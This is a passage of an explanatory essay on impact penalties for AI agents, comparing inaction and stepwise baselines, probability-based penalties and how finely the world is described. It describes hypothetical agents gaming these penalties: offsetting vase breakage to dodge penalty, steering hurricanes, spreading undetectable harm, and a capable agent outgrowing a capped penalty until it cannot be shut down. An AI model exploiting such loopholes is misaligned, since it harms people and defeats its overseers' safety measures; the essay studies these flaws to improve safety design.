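Arbital warns that this could make a penalty work in training and fail later. The agent learns in a small model where its actions have few consequences, and the designers see it choose plans with few side effects. If the penalty has a ceiling, a more capable version finds that all its plans reach that ceiling, and it behaves as if it had no penalty. By then the agent may be too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

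Keeping the agent ignorant is a poor solution because it has to predict the consequences of its actions to avoid harmful ones. Lindner and colleagues conclude that an agent that predicts better needs a more discerning penalty.

### Whether a one-step comparison helps

Stepwise inaction removes some of the effect of randomness. After the visitor has left, each new copy starts from the room as it actually is, whether the vase is whole or broken. Chance can therefore create a mismatch only at the step when the visitor passes the vase, rather than at every step from then on.

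Attainable utility handles randomness better still. Naiff and Goel point out that its baseline isn't random, because it consists of Q-values, which are already averages over possible outcomes. If the agent takes the no-op, the method compares each Q-value with itself, so the penalty is exactly zero whatever the visitor does.

Chaos is harder to avoid. Lindner and colleagues argue that the problem is the same for both inaction baselines, since the world after an action differs fundamentally from the world after a no-op. A penalty without rollouts would be barely affected by changes in the weather, because a small disturbance has little time to grow in a single step. But it would also miss the eventual breaking of a vase falling from a high building, and a rollout long enough to include such delayed harm also gives the weather time to diverge.

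The two baselines then distort behaviour in different ways. Under the inaction baseline, the weather in the two worlds diverges completely soon after the agent's first action. The agent is penalised for this difference at every later step whether or not it acts again, so the weather penalty gives it no further reason to hold back. Under stepwise inaction with rollouts, each new action changes the weather again and adds a new penalty, while waiting adds none. The agent therefore has a reason to act as rarely as possible, even if many small, careful steps would do less damage.

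### Comparing probabilities instead of histories

Armstrong and Levinstein met the same problem when they proposed comparing an AI's world with one in which it was never switched on. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter before a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They argue that this shouldn't count as a high impact, because many minor events could have swung such an election. Their penalty compares probabilities so that it measures the changes one could have predicted beforehand.

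Lindner and colleagues suggest applying this idea to today's penalties. Let A be the agent's actions and B the actions that the default policy would have taken. Instead of comparing two histories, the designer compares

p(*s*ₜ | A) with p(*s*ₜ | B)

where each is the probability of the state *s*ₜ, averaged over every disturbance that didn't come from the agent. The penalty is some measure of the difference between the two distributions. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had turned this into a working penalty.

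The program has to estimate each probability first and subtract afterwards, as Armstrong explained in an earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*. Suppose a hurricane will strike one of 20 coasts, all equally likely, and the agent's movements will unpredictably change which one. Each coast has a 5% chance in both worlds, so the difference is zero. But if the program calculates the probability that the hurricane strikes different coasts in the two worlds, the result is 95%. One of Naiff and Goel's illustrative formulas has this flaw, because it measures the distance between two states before averaging.

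A butterfly can affect whether a particular storm occurs without making storms any more or less likely. The philosophy paper *Causation Beyond Manipulation* supports this distinction, arguing that people misread the butterfly effect when they take it to mean that a butterfly changes the probability of a storm.

Wainwright and Eckersley's test score in SafeLife is already a comparison of this kind. The program lets both boards evolve for another 1,000 steps after the run and records how often each square contains each type of cell. It then calculates how far the cells of one board would have to move to match the other. Because 1,000 samples don't give exact frequencies, two boards with random patterns still differ by about 10% of the average number of random cells even if the agent leaves those patterns alone. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 1%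 would take about 100,000 samples.

This shortcut works because SafeLife's patterns soon settle down or keep regrowing, so one board shows the whole range of possibilities over time. It wouldn't work for the visitor's vase, because once the vase breaks, it stays broken in all of the next 1,000 states. The designer would have to simulate many separate visits to find the 10% rate.

### Broken vases that cancel out

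For the vase, the penalty is now the difference between two breakage rates. An idle agent leaves the rate at 10% and receives no penalty, even if the visitor happens to break the vase, and the two cases being compared don't need to share the same random events. An agent that guards the vase lowers the rate to 0%, and one that always breaks it raises the rate to 100%.

But suppose there are 100 visits, each with a new vase, and the visitor would knock over ten of the vases. If the agent prevents those ten accidents but breaks ten other vases because they are in its way, the overall breakage rate is still 10%.

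| What the agent does | Separate luck | Same luck | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Guards every vase | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Breaks every vase | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Prevents ten accidents and breaks ten other vases | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0 |

The last agent gets no penalty for the ten vases it broke. It also has a reason to prevent accidents, since each vase it saves lets it break another without penalty. This is a form of offsetting in which the benefit and the damage can fall on different people.

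The two medical treatments from the previous section show the same gap. Both raise the survival rate by 30 percentage points, and Richens and colleagues prove that such a difference always equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. This is 30 − 0 for the first treatment and 40 − 10 for the second, so the second treatment's harm can't be seen from the survival rates alone.

A designer could catch the agent with the vases by calculating the probabilities separately for each visit, using what the agent knows at the time. When the agent is about to break a vase, the chance of breakage is 100% with its action and perhaps 10% without it. However, the more the agent knows, the closer each probability is to 0% or 100%. If the agent knows everything, the method again compares two single histories, and the penalty again includes differences caused by chaos.

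In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one commenter argued that this limit is very far away. The predictable effect of one small event on a hurricane drops off exponentially with the number of other causes about which the agent is unsure. Suppose a storm forms if an odd number of 51 small events occur, and the agent controls one of them. Changing that event always changes whether the storm forms, but its effect on the storm's probability depends on how well the agent can predict the other 50:

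| Confidence about each of the other 50 events | Change in the storm's probability |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.00001 |
| 99% | 0.36 |
| 99.9% | 0.90 |

Real weather has far more than 51 causes, so even a very capable agent may stay near the top of the table. AI Impacts similarly argues that no intelligence can plan where a pinball will go after more than a few bounces. But some consequences of small acts are predictable. If the AI in the election example knows that apricots will make Alice win, the probabilities differ sharply and the penalty counts the whole election. Filan thinks this penalty may be right, because an AI free to decide many closely balanced outcomes could greatly change the world's course.

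### How much detail to compare

The result also depends on how finely the designer describes the world. A description based on average temperatures would distinguish ordinary cooling from an ice age, while one based on the positions of molecules would not. A description can also be too coarse. In Filan's second data-centre example, the AI aims hurricanes at industrial countries to reduce the emissions that warm the planet, without increasing the number of hurricanes. Comparing the probability of a hurricane in each region would detect this, but comparing only the worldwide total would not.

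Arbital raises the concern that counting only foreseeable effects would let an agent release a poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. If the poison kills 1,000 random people in a city of a million, each person's risk of dying rises by only 0.1 percentage points, which might seem negligible in a comparison of individual risks. In this case the coarser description reveals the harm, because the total number of deaths would almost certainly be about 1,000 higher.

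Adding more variables can weaken Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty, which is the largest difference in probability for any combination of values. With 30 independent yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to go either way, every combination has a probability of about one in a billion. An AI could replace all the likely futures with equally varied but entirely different ones, and the largest difference would still be about one in a billion. Adding up the differences over all combinations would avoid this. Armstrong and Levinstein mention softer alternatives to the maximum but don't develop them.

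Lindner and colleagues doubt that coarse descriptions can solve the problem of chaos, because its effects also show up at large scales, for instance in whether it rains on a given day. A more advanced agent might also replace the designer's description with a finer one of its own to predict better. The designer would then no longer control how much detail the penalty compares.
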